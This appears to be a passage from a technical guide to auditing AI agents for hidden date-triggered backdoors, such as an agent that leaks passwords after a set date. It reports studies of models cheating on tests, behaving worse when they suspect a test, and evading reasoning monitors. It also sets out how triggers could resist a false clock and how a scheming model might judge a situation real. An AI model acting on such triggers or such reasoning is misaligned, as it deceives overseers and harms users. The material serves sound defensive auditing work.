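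These thresholds help an auditor decide whether a date caused a behavior. If an agent leaks a password even once, the auditor should investigate, whether or not the statistics link the leak to the date.

### Ordinary sensitivity to the prompt

Changing the date can have a statistically significant effect that has nothing to do with time, because models react to almost any change in their input. Zahran and colleagues measured this sensitivity by counting the answers that switched between correct and incorrect. A median of 6.6% switched between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, and 4.3% switched when the date moved by one day. When the date stayed fixed and only the number of prompts processed together changed, which alters the rounding in the computer's calculations, 4.2% switched.

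Gains and losses largely canceled out, so the overall score moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points. An auditor who compares individual answers will therefore find many differences between any two dates. With randomness turned off, these differences also repeat exactly, so a repeatable difference on one prompt is not evidence of a trigger.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the date mostly changes answers the model is unsure of. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B assigned an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same on every date of 2024, but only 42% to answers that changed. A changed choice is therefore better evidence of a date trigger when the model otherwise makes that choice confidently. But confidence is an imperfect guide, since Gemma 3 4B averaged 89% even on the answers that changed.

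Longer answers are also more sensitive to the date. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 on mathematics problems that the model worked out step by step. An early change in wording can change the rest of the answer. Agents write far more than either kind of test requires, so auditors should expect even more variation from them.

### Controls

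Suppose the expense-claims agent leaks passwords when its stated date is January 1, 2027. The auditor can use three controls to find out what triggers the leak.

One control keeps the date in 2026 but puts the same digits somewhere else, such as by changing the company's address to 2027 Mill Road. If the leaks continue, the trigger responds to the digits rather than the date. This is plausible because a direction in Olmo 2's activations that carried the year in a sentence also responded to other four-digit numbers. Another control writes the date differently, as in "New Year's Day, twenty twenty-seven". The last control makes a neutral change of the same token length, such as moving the office from Leeds to Derby.

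| Prompt | Trigger responds to the digits "2027" | Trigger responds to the meaning of the date | Ordinary sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Leaks | Leaks | Small differences |
| A 2026 date and the address 2027 Mill Road | Leaks | No leaks | Small differences |
| New Year's Day, twenty twenty-seven | No leaks | Leaks | Small differences |
| A 2026 date and an office in Derby | No leaks | No leaks | Small differences |

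If the leaks appear only with "January 1, 2027", the trigger may require that exact wording, so the auditor should try other formats before drawing a conclusion. The street address would not set off a trigger that needs a longer string such as "Current year: 2027".

One neutral change is not enough to show how much a model normally varies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that changing the user's location moved Llama 3.1 8B's scores about as much as changing the date. An auditor could make 19 neutral changes and compare their effects with the date's. If the date had no special effect, it would produce the largest of the 20 effects only one time in 20.

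The order of the runs also matters, because the provider may change the model during the audit. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Anthropic's Sonnet 5 the same questions every day, including what its training cutoff was. The model usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered the end of August. On those days its comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71, and its ratings of proposed reforms also changed. The researchers suspect that the company served a different model or configuration under the same name.

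If an auditor had tested a 2026 date before that change and a 2028 date during it, the longer comments would have looked like an effect of the date. The auditor can avoid this mistake by testing the dates in random order within each session. Running the baseline at both the start and the end would also reveal any change in between.

### The winter break test

The December 2023 test behind ChatGPT's supposed "winter break" illustrates several of these problems. Developer Rob Lynch collected 477 answers from GPT-4 Turbo under a May date and 477 under a December date, and found that the May answers were on average 212 characters longer. He compared the averages with a t-test, which weighs the difference between them against the variation among individual answers. Willison recorded a *p*-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, which means that if the two prompts produced answers of the same average length,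 a gap this large would appear less than once in four million tests.

The small *p*-value reflects the large number of runs more than the size of the effect. It implies that the answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so the gap of 212 was about a third of a standard deviation. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a random May answer would be longer than a random December answer about 59% of the time.

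Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, disputed the result, arguing that the t-test was invalid because the lengths did not follow a bell curve (van der Watt, 2023, *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*). Arawjo reran the experiment with a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. The objection is weaker with 477 answers per month, because the average length of so many answers closely follows a bell curve even if the individual lengths do not.

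Arawjo probably used 80 answers per month. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a replication of that size, with a *p*-value of about 0.089. It does not name who ran the replication, but the replication used ChainForge, a tool Arawjo created. With 80 answers per month, a t-test would detect a difference as large as Lynch's only about 57% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 140 answers per month. Failing to find the difference with 80 is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist.

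The more serious weakness is that Lynch used only one task. *Can We Count on LLMs?* calls generalizing from a single prompt the "fixed-effect fallacy", and found that seemingly trivial changes to a prompt could shift GPT-4's accuracy by far more than random variation would explain. Lynch's 477 repetitions measured the difference between two prompts precisely, but they could not show whether other tasks, or other dates in May and December, would give the same result.

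Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and could be due to chance. Given the *p*-value, chance variation among the answers is unlikely to explain the difference, but Lynch could still have happened to choose an unusual task or pair of dates. Testing 40 tasks with 12 answers each would have taken almost the same number of runs per month and supported a broader conclusion, especially with several dates in each month and some neutral changes for comparison.

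The Ximalaya Technology Team puts the cost of Lynch's test at about $28, which is about three cents per answer. At that price, the search for a one-day trigger would cost about $3,100 for one task and $155,000 for 50. Testing an agent that spends an hour on each task would cost far more.

### Fake dates in economic forecasting

A date can also change a model's answers because the model's training data covered what happened then. This is a problem for economists, who often test a forecasting method by applying it to past dates and comparing the forecasts with the real outcomes. A language model's training data may include those outcomes. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* uses the term lookahead bias for the error caused when such information enters an analysis meant to use only earlier information. The paper found evidence of this bias in models that predicted election winners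 from candidates' biographies and companies' risks from their earnings calls.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) used false dates to look for this bias. In one prompt, they gave the date as May 15, 2005, listed the latest US interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and asked for the interest rate a year later. They told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 15, 2002. In another prompt, they kept the same figures and limit but changed the date to February 15, 2030. A model that obeyed the limit should have made similar forecasts both times, because it would have used the same figures and the same knowledge up to 2002.

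They tested three open models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, on forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. The economic figures came from 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025. For each quarter, they collected 100 forecasts under the real date and 100 under the fake one, 144,000 in all.

Eliseev and Seleznev compared two sets of forecasts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two sets in the share of forecasts at or below any given value. They then shuffled the labels "real" and "fake" 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a gap as large. All three models failed the test, with statistically significant gaps for all three kinds of forecast even after a Bonferroni correction for the 80 quarters.

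A longer sweep using this method needs more shuffles. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.0001. Correcting for 80 quarters raises it to 0.008, which is still significant. Correcting for 3,650 days raises it to 0.365, so no date could be significant, however strong its effect. A sweep of that length needs at least 73,000 shuffles per date.

The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The figures for November 2008 included an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. Under the real date, the models usually took these figures as a sign that a recession was starting, while under the 2030 date they worried more about inflation. DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often seemed to follow from the figures alone. Only the comparison with 2030 gave a reason to suspect that it was using other knowledge, so reading an agent's explanation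 can't replace running the same task under another date.

A second version of the test let the models use information up to the date of the economic figures. This can introduce what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model has a great deal of information about the circumstances of 2008 and none about those of 2030, so its forecasts may differ even if it never looks ahead. All three models failed this version too. In one explicit leak, Qwen3 was given a stated date of August 15, 2008, but based its inflation forecast partly on a sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

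Eliseev and Seleznev also checked whether the models were sensitive to the date itself. They set the knowledge limit at August 2025, close to the models' release, and compared forecasts under many future dates up to 2035, when the models could not remember any events. Most of the differences were much smaller than those between the real and fake dates, but with the figures for February 2025, Qwen3's forecasts of inflation and growth varied about as much among future dates as between the real and fake ones.

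Some of Qwen3's growth forecasts also followed the seasons, so a fake date in February was a poor comparison for a real date in August. When Eliseev and Seleznev used the same month of 2030 instead, the seasonal differences mostly disappeared, but large differences between the real and fake dates remained. Auditors who want to isolate the effect of the year should keep the month and day the same.

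The forecasts depend on the date, but lookahead bias explains them better than a hidden trigger does. The same pattern appeared in three models from different developers, and the largest differences came at the times of famous events covered in all three models' training data. The models recalled different events depending on the date. In an audit, a task about the economy or the news could produce a similar difference in a model with no trigger.

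To distinguish a date trigger from a response to events in the training data, an auditor can use tasks whose correct answers don't depend on the date, such as checking the arithmetic in an expense claim. The auditor can also compare two dates after the training data ends, such as June 2028 and June 2029. The data covers no events from either month, so such events can't explain a difference in behavior. If the agent leaks passwords on only one of those dates, and the controls rule out ordinary sensitivity to the prompt, a trigger becomes the more likely explanation.

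## When the model recognizes that the date is false

The controls for a date sweep depend on the model accepting each date as true. A model that doubts the date may also doubt the rest of its situation, which can change its behavior even if it has no trigger. Some models have also doubted the date when it was true.

### Models that reject the true date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model's training data ran only through 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accused Karpathy of trickery and gaslighting, and The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date. Once it could search the web,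 it accepted the date and responded, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now," as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, records an earlier model's reasoning in more detail. A user's script had produced output dated 2025, which Gemini 2.5 attributed to "a system clock issue on the user's machine". When the user told it that the date was April 3, 2025, it considered four explanations, all of which assumed that the user was wrong: a typo, a sincere mistake, a test of its knowledge, and a computer clock set to the wrong year. It then replied that its "internal system clock" showed April 3, 2024, although it had no clock.

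Other users in the thread described similar trouble. One kept giving Gemini evidence of the date until it concluded that the user was sending information from 2025 back to 2024. Another wrote that Gemini kept blaming a company network problem on a wrong date, so the user looked for a fault that did not exist. These are anecdotes, but the second shows how a model with no hidden purpose can do its work differently because it rejects the date.

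A model with web access can still doubt the date. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro about current events and read the reasoning behind its answers. The model had found genuine news but suspected that it was satire or came from an invented world. In one case the prompt stated the correct date, and the model took this as further evidence that somebody was testing it with made-up information. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so an auditor who read only those would have missed the doubt.

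In Google DeepMind's experiments, date confusion continued with documents dated 2026, and Gemini 3 Flash could learn it from a larger Gemini model's answers. Newer Gemini models could inherit it the same way, so auditors should check each version.

A model trained on data through early 2026 may treat the year 2028 much as Gemini 3 treated 2025. A sweep that moves the date past the training cutoff can therefore change both the date and whether the model believes its situation is real. Andon Labs' simulation, in which GPT-5 mini noticed two conflicting dates, showed that such a conflict can undermine this belief. The Gemini reports show that the belief can fail even when all the dates agree.

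The model's behavior also depends on why it thinks the date is false. If it blames a faulty clock, it may keep working as though the year were 2024, and a trigger that depends on its belief about the date will not activate. If it treats the date as part of a story, it may act as though the date were real. If it suspects a test, its behavior may depend on what it thinks the test is for.

### When suspicion makes behavior worse

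Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026) that Gemini does not reliably behave better when it thinks somebody is testing it. The team measured "frame awareness", a model's recognition that its situation is not exactly as presented, such as when it is a test, a story, or an invitation to play a role.

The researchers used three public sets of scenarios. ODCV-Bench has 40 tasks that put a goal in conflict with ethics. In one, a clinic needs complete patient records before an audit, and the model has to decide whether to invent missing data. The researchers collected 400 runs of these tasks.

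In Secret Number, the model has 15 guesses to find a number from 1 to 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program responds with "higher" or "lower", but the direction is wrong 30% of the time. Fifteen guesses are usually too few with this much error, although 11 would always be enough if the feedback were reliable. The model can cheat by opening the file that contains the answer. The researchers ran this 60 times, half with permission to give up. Gemini cheated somewhat less when it could give up, but still did so often.

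The third set, Agentic Misalignment, casts the model as an AI assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that an executive who is about to wipe it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The researchers ran this scenario 100 times.

A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, read Gemini's full reasoning and rated its frame awareness from 0 to 5. The judge looked for language implying that somebody had designed the situation for a purpose, so ordinary remarks such as "the prompt says" did not count. A score of 2 or more counted as clear awareness, and the researchers checked many of the ratings by hand.

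In runs with clear awareness of the false date, Gemini's rate of unethical behavior was barely lower than across all its runs. Within those runs, the rate varied widely depending on what Gemini thought the situation was.

| What Gemini thought it faced | Example from its reasoning | Unethical actions compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| A trap or jailbreak attempt | "This is a honeypot instruction." | It avoided them |
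| A safety test | "This is a classic AI ethics test" | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | "this is an incredibly clever puzzle!" | More |
| A simulation or role-play | "I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation" | More |

The quotations about an ethics test and a clever puzzle come from the same run, in which Gemini recognized the test, then focused on the puzzle and manipulated the data anyway. A model can interpret its situation in more than one way, and it may not act on the interpretation it mentions first.

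These results are correlational, and Google DeepMind has no direct evidence that seeing the situation as a puzzle caused the worse behavior. Gemini might have called it a puzzle to justify what it was already inclined to do. The researchers doubt this, because evaluators usually judge a model by its actions, so a false excuse in its reasoning would gain it nothing. Their argument makes it unlikely that Gemini was deliberately trying to fool evaluators, but it is weaker against ordinary rationalization, which a model could do without trying to persuade anyone.

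Differences among the scenarios could also produce the pattern. The prompt for Secret Number explicitly describes a measure of reasoning ability, so Gemini correctly identified the task as a test of ability, and Gemini might have used the answer file however it interpreted the scenario. Comparing different interpretations of the same scenario would provide stronger evidence. There is also less evidence on traps and simulations, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's suspicions mostly concerned safety tests and puzzles.

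The researchers saw similar behavior in Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably acted ethically in all three sets of scenarios, so other models may not respond to suspicion as Gemini does.

### When suspicion makes behavior better

Results from Anthropic's Claude models give more support to the usual expectation. Google DeepMind cites the system card for Claude Opus, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Claude misbehaved less often when its reasoning mentioned a possible test. That is also a correlation, but when Anthropic used steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, to make Claude mention tests less, Claude misbehaved more often.

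*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering against voiced awareness made the model more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in honeypots, scenarios that offer a tempting opportunity to do wrong. Steering comes closer to establishing a cause because the researchers decide which runs receive it, but the extra misbehavior might still come from side effects of the steering.

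Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's evaluators found Sonnet 4.5 voicing suspicions of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially in strange scenarios. Anthropic still considered the model safe but called for more realistic tests.

The same pattern appears in robot control. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected an evaluation and 39% of those where it did not. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected an evaluation. But in one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a simulated test, guessed that it was probably supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it.

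Other research has found that recognizing a test has little effect on behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) surveys earlier work and distinguishes recognizing a test from acting on that recognition. In one study it cites, only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% in compliance depending on whether they thought they were being observed. Another found that voiced awareness had a limited effect on behavior. Auditors therefore have no general correction to apply, since suspicion can raise the rate of misbehavior, lower it or leave it unchanged.

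Evaluators have nonetheless begun to treat high awareness as a reason to distrust good results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion so often. In September 2026, the AI news publication Transformer reported a similar judgment by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. OpenAI acknowledged in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

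According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An auditor who gives the model a false date therefore has more reason to expect it to be suspicious and less reason to trust that its reasoning will reveal the suspicion.

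### How suspicion distorts a date sweep

Let *s*_d be the probability that a model suspects its situation is not real when the date is *d*. The probability of a behavior on that date is

*P*(behavior | *d*) = *s*_d × *P*(behavior | *d*, suspicious) + (1 − *s*_d) × *P*(behavior | *d*, not suspicious).

Changing the date can change *s*_d as well as the two probabilities it multiplies. A sweep measures only the total.

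Suppose a model has no date trigger. Whatever the date, it sends a confidential file to the wrong person in 2% of runs when it believes the situation is real, and in 20% when it thinks it is solving a puzzle. If it thinks it is solving a puzzle in 10% of runs dated December 2026 and 60% of runs dated June 2028, it will send the file in 3.8% of the first group and 12.8% of the second. The gap of nine percentage points is real, and more runs will only make it look more certain, but it arises because the model more often thinks the later runs are puzzles.

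The controls for digits and wording would not detect this mistake. A model that doubts the year 2027 will probably also doubt "New Year's Day, twenty twenty-seven", and it has no reason to doubt an office at 2027 Mill Road. The results would match those of a trigger that responds to the meaning of the date.

Suspicion can also hide a trigger. Suppose an agent leaks passwords in half of its runs when it believes the date is 2028 or later, but never when it suspects a trap. If it suspects a trap in 90% of the auditor's runs, the leak rate falls to 5%. The acceptance share *a* in the sampling formula is then 0.1, and the auditor needs 59 runs instead of five for a 95% chance of seeing a leak. Once 2028 arrives, genuine news and messages could remove the agent's doubt, and it would start leaking passwords.

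### Looking for doubt in the reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, an auditor can have another model read it for signs of doubt. *Propensity Inference* (2026) includes a simple instruction to check whether the AI suspects or believes that it is in a test or an artificial scenario, with a list of typical words to look for, such as "roleplay", "simulation" and "hypothetical".

The auditor should check separately whether the model doubts the date, whether it blames a clock or a typo, and whether it suspects a test. Gemini 2.5 first blamed the clock without mentioning a test, so a search for the word "test" would have missed its doubt. The auditor should also check what kind of test the model suspects, because Gemini behaved very differently when it suspected a trap than when it suspected a puzzle. Runs under the real date need the same checks, because the model may doubt that date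 too.

Different judges can agree closely on such questions. *SayDo* checked its results with a second classifier from another model family and got similar rates of suspicion. But agreement shows only that the judges read the text similarly, and the text may leave out what the model noticed.

Models may be suspicious more often than they say. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which models without a separate reasoning stage mentioned evaluations less than 1% of the time, though their behavior did not clearly suggest they were unaware. Some providers also withhold the full reasoning. *SayDo* found no sign of evaluation awareness in Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, but examined only summaries of it.

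*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterward whether it recognized the evaluation does not reveal whether it had done so while it was working. A model that says yes may have thought of it only because it was asked.

Such questions can still measure how suspicious a situation looks to a model when it considers the matter. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked about each in several ways. If *v*_k is 1 when the answer to question *k* points to an evaluation and 0 when it does not, the transcript's score over *K* questions is

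*P*(eval) = (1/*K*) Σ *v*_k.

The researchers then estimated how often a model gives a random evaluation transcript a higher score than a random transcript from real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each closed-source family the newest model did best.

An auditor can show the model the opening of a task in two versions that differ only in the date, then compare scores for how much each version looks like a test to the model. If the score is 0.3 under December 2026 and 0.7 under June 2028, the later date makes the task look more like a test. Ending the opening before the agent's first action keeps the agent's behavior from influencing the score.

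A fixed set of questions that worked well for one model made others look less aware than they were, so auditors should choose and word the questions for the model under test, using examples whose origin they know. The score measures only what the model can recognize when asked, but *s*_d depends on what the model considers while doing the task.

### Looking for doubt in the activations

If the model's weights are available, an auditor can use a linear probe to look for suspicion that the model does not express. The probe computes a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers set the probe's weights by training it on prompts labeled as coming from tests or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite one study that successfully probed Llama 3.3 70B and another that did so across four open model families.

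A probe like this may respond to the format of a test rather than to the model's doubt. Real prompts tend to be shorter and less structured than test prompts, so a probe can score well by recognizing numbered lists and headings. It could then miss doubt caused by a false date in a casual message. A probe for date audits would need different training examples, which present the same task with dates the model accepts and dates it rejects.

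Researchers can check a probe on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have the property they want to study. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one that adds type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when it classifies a conversation as an evaluation. The hints reveal this classification even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. Researchers could train a similar model to add a harmless label whenever it doubts the date, then test whether a judge or probe flags the same cases. A judge or probe that works on that model might still fail on another, because training the model to show its doubt may also make the doubt easier to detect.

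### Rewriting scenarios for realism

An auditor can also try to prevent suspicion by making the scenario look more like real use. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tested this on 371 role-playing prompts that made no attempt at realism. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each prompt five times in the style of an ordinary user, and a probe selected the version that looked most like real use. Six models answered the originals and the rewrites, and another model classified each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

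All six models deceived less after the rewriting. Claude 4.1 Opus gave 104 fewer deceptive answers, a fall of 28 percentage points, and the other five gave between 9 and 32 fewer. The size of the average fall is less certain than its direction. Xiong and colleagues report 12.4 points, but their counts imply 9.4, because the percentage for one model does not match its count. An abstract of *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* on the NeurIPS website gives 25.5%.

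The result fits Gemini's tendency to behave worse in scenarios it treats as fiction, but the rewriting may also have changed the task. In the original scenarios, the model was told to play a character. Claude was instructed to rewrite each one as a short first-person account ending with a question such as "what should I say when ...?" A model might lie when playing a character but still give honest advice, so the drop in deception could come from the change in task rather than from greater realism.

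The rewrites also remained fairly unrealistic by the researchers' own measure. Only 26.4% scored above the probe's threshold for real use, up from 14.8%. The probe used activations from Llama 3.3 70B, so its scores are only indirect evidence of how Claude or GPT-4.1 interpreted the prompts.

An auditor who rewrites the prompts for a date audit should keep the task the same. Instead of "Assume that it is June 2028", the prompt can contain a forwarded email with that date in its header. The auditor can also remove details that make the scenario seem contrived, such as a deadline minutes away and a manager who is on a plane. The prompts for the real-date runs need the same edits, or the comparison will mix the effect of the date with the effect of the rewriting.

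Google DeepMind warns that realism has a drawback, because models rarely do anything surprising in a scenario without some drama. This drawback may matter less for planted triggers. The agents in *SilentCall* leaked credentials during ordinary work, so an auditor looking for a trigger like theirs can use a routine task.

### Separating the date from the suspicion

Comparing only the runs rated as free of voiced doubt, and discarding the rest, can mislead an auditor. The runs that remain may have easier tasks or shorter reasoning, and a model that is about to misbehave may mention a simulation as an excuse, as Mythos 5 may have done. It is better to vary the date and the level of suspicion separately.

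One way is to include a false date that the model finds plausible. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, tended to assume that the year was 2024, so in February 2026 it found 2024 easier to believe than the true date. Suppose an auditor had tested it then under 2024, 2026 and 2028, and had found little doubt in 2024 and equal doubt, of the same kind, in the other two years. The true date, 2026, would then serve as a control for suspicion.

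| When the behavior appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 2026 and 2028 | Suspicion, or a trigger that covers both years |
| 2028 only | A trigger that covers 2028 |
| 2024 only | A trigger that covers 2024, or ordinary bad behavior that suspicion suppresses |
| In none of the three | No trigger for these years, or one that suspicion suppresses |

If a model accepts the present date, an auditor can choose a plausible false date from the months between its training cutoff and today. For example, GPT-6 Astra in December 2026 has little reason to doubt a clock that reads October. If it behaves differently when the clock reads October than when it reads December, suspicion that the date is false is unlikely to be the cause. But if it behaves well when the clock reads October and badly when it reads June 2028, the auditor still can't tell whether the later date or greater suspicion is responsible.

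An auditor can test whether suspicion alone explains the bad behavior by raising suspicion without changing the date. In a second set of December 2026 runs, the auditor can add clues such as an obviously invented company name or a stray file called "scenario" until the model expresses as much doubt as it does under 2028. If the bad behavior becomes as common as it is under 2028, suspicion is enough to explain it. If it stays rare in the December runs, the date itself probably matters. The kind of doubt has to match as well as the amount, since an invented company might make the model suspect a puzzle rather than the broken clock that a 2028 date suggests.

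A sudden change in behavior between neighboring days is also hard to attribute to suspicion. Suppose an agent never leaks passwords on June 30, 2027, but leaks them in half its runs on July 1. A model that doubts one of those dates should doubt the other about equally, so the jump suggests a trigger. Suspicion would more likely make the leak rate rise gradually as the date moves further from the training cutoff. The halving search for a start date already ends with two neighboring days, so the auditor only has to rate the model's doubt on each.

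New Year's Day is a harder case because a model may react to the year number alone. It might accept December 31, 2026, as the real date but reject January 1, 2027. The auditor can repeat the comparison at the boundary between 2027 and 2028, but a model that already rejects 2027 may show no further change there. For a trigger that starts with a new year, runs that keep the real date and add suspicion are a better check.

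## Triggers that a false clock does not set off

A model that accepts a false date without suspicion may still have a trigger that the date does not set off, because the trigger may also require something else. A date sweep that finds no triggered behavior counts only against triggers whose conditions the auditor's false evidence would have met. The table orders triggers by how hard it is to supply the false evidence they require.

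| What the auditor has to supply | Can an auditor supply it in 2026 for a date in 2028? |
|---|---|
| A stated date | Yes, by changing a few words |
| Several signals that agree | Yes, if the auditor controls all of them |
| A long history of elapsed time or use | Yes, but someone has to generate the history |
| Knowledge of events that have not happened | Only an invented version |
| A signal that nobody can produce before its time | No |

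### One date or many signals

A sweep is a strong test for a trigger that needs only a stated date, provided the auditor tries the right date in the right format. Some malware has a trigger this simple. For example, GoldMax stores its trigger as a single date and time, according to MITRE ATT&CK, so changing the clock should be enough to set it off.

A trigger that needs several signals is harder to set off because one mistake can keep it inactive. The malware EvilBunny measures time through three different system functions before and after a pause, and stops if the results reveal a sandbox. If an auditor correctly forges nine of the ten signals a trigger requires but overlooks the tenth, the trigger will stay off, and the run will look the same as one with a harmless model. Auditors should record which signals they controlled in each run, because a clean result covers only triggers that rely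 on those signals alone.

Vojta argues in *If this were a test, how much would it cost?* that the work of faking a situation grows faster than the number of details, because each detail has to agree with all the others. Ten details form 45 pairs that could conflict, and a hundred form 4,950. The model needs to notice only a few oddities. Even if a filter replaced every date on the web, online stores promoting Christmas goods would contradict a clock set to summer.

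Vojta's main concern is a capable model that wants to misbehave but acts well by default. Such a model can estimate the resources needed to fake its situation and misbehave only if no evaluator would plausibly commit that much, so it does not have to prove that the situation is real. A false date that takes few resources to set up would therefore not trigger the misbehavior.

One reader objected that the model can't determine when the test is taking place, because an evaluator in 2032 with much better tools could be testing it on data that ends in 2026. Vojta agreed that such retroactive tests are worth running, but replied that the model could still rule out a trap set at the apparent date. An opportunity that seems to arise in 2028 might be genuine or a reconstruction from 2032, and the model might act despite that risk. Vojta offers the cost argument as a conjecture, without a formal proof.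 It applies only to models that plan ahead, whereas a planted trigger may respond to an easily made forgery as readily as to the real thing.

The auditor's best option is to give the agent fewer signals, for example by testing it on a closed network. A clean result there does not carry over to an agent that browses the web.

### A long history

Some malware waits for a period after it arrives on a computer before it acts. MITRE ATT&CK lists Crimson, which can check that it has been on a computer for at least 15 days, and SUNBURST, which stayed dormant for up to two weeks. Whether a false clock helps depends on how the program measures the delay. XCSSET waits until 12 hours after the creation time of a particular file, so an analyst can end the wait by changing the file's timestamp or the clock. Raindrop delays itself by running a calculation, and changing the date does not speed up the calculation.

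An AI agent's history consists of its saved notes, files, messages and finished tasks. A fresh session dated June 2028 has none of these. If a behavior appears only after the agent has processed thousands of claims, no run in an ordinary sweep will trigger it, whatever date the run shows.

The auditor can generate a history by running the agent through a year of work at high speed under a false clock. An agent that handles 200 claims a day would handle 73,000 in a year. At three cents each, the price of an answer in the winter break test, they would cost about $2,200. The auditor would pay this only once, because every later run could start from a copy of the agent's memory. Longer tasks would cost far more. Invented claims may also become repetitive, which could make the agent suspect a test.

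An auditor can avoid inventing a history by copying a real one from the memory of an agent already in use. The copy also contains confidential information about staff and customers, so the auditor has to protect it as carefully as the original. Its history stops when the copy is made. An agent deployed in June 2026 has six months of history in December, and the auditor has to simulate anything beyond that.

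### Events that have not happened

A model trained in 2026 can judge an invented headline from 2028 only by whether it is plausible and fits the other evidence. Invented news may therefore set off a trigger that responds to any event after the training cutoff.

Inventing events works less well if the trigger needs a particular event. An auditor can test each likely winner of a scheduled election, but nobody can list every accident, invention or war that might occur. *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* argues that the future contains many things testers cannot predict or simulate, and that any of them could reveal to a model that it is in the real world. The auditor can test a few probable events now and the others only after they happen.

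### Countdowns that resist analysis

Crandall and colleagues, who use temporal search to look for a program's trigger date, also considered attackers who know the method. They asked whether a program could count down to a specific time in a cryptographically secure way, so that nobody could predict the event or its timing by analyzing the program.

One candidate is a cryptocounter, a counter designed to hide its value from anyone who examines it. An analyst can still advance it. If the program adds one every second, the analyst can make it count much faster. Some designs would also let the analyst add larger numbers, so that several processors could search different parts of the countdown at once. An attacker could instead tie the count to the computer's speed, but would then have to allow for the slowest machine the program might run on, and a faster one would finish early. Crandall and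 colleagues left the question open for programs with no trusted outside party to rely on.

They connected it to time-lock puzzles. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. The solver must square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*, and repeat this many times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't speed this up.

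For example, with *n* = 77 and a starting number of 2, squaring five times and keeping only the remainder after each division by 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4. The final 4 is the remainder of 2³². Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out that the remainders repeat whenever the exponent rises by 30, so 2³² has the same remainder as 2², which is 4. The person who sets the puzzle knows the factors of *n* and can take this shortcut. If *n* has hundreds of digits, everyone else has to do all the squarings.

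A time-lock puzzle takes a set amount of computation to solve, so changing the clock has no effect on it, but a faster computer shortens the delay. In 1999, Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35 that was supposed to last about 35 years. It lasted about 20, and Rivest congratulated the solvers in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. An agent that relied on such a puzzle would have to keep a processor busy throughout the delay, which its operator could notice.

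### Signed public values

A trusted outside party makes the problem much easier for an attacker. *Time-lock encryption* points out that a completely trustworthy person can hold the key until the right moment. A public source plays a similar role when it publishes a new value at regular intervals, along with the time and a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

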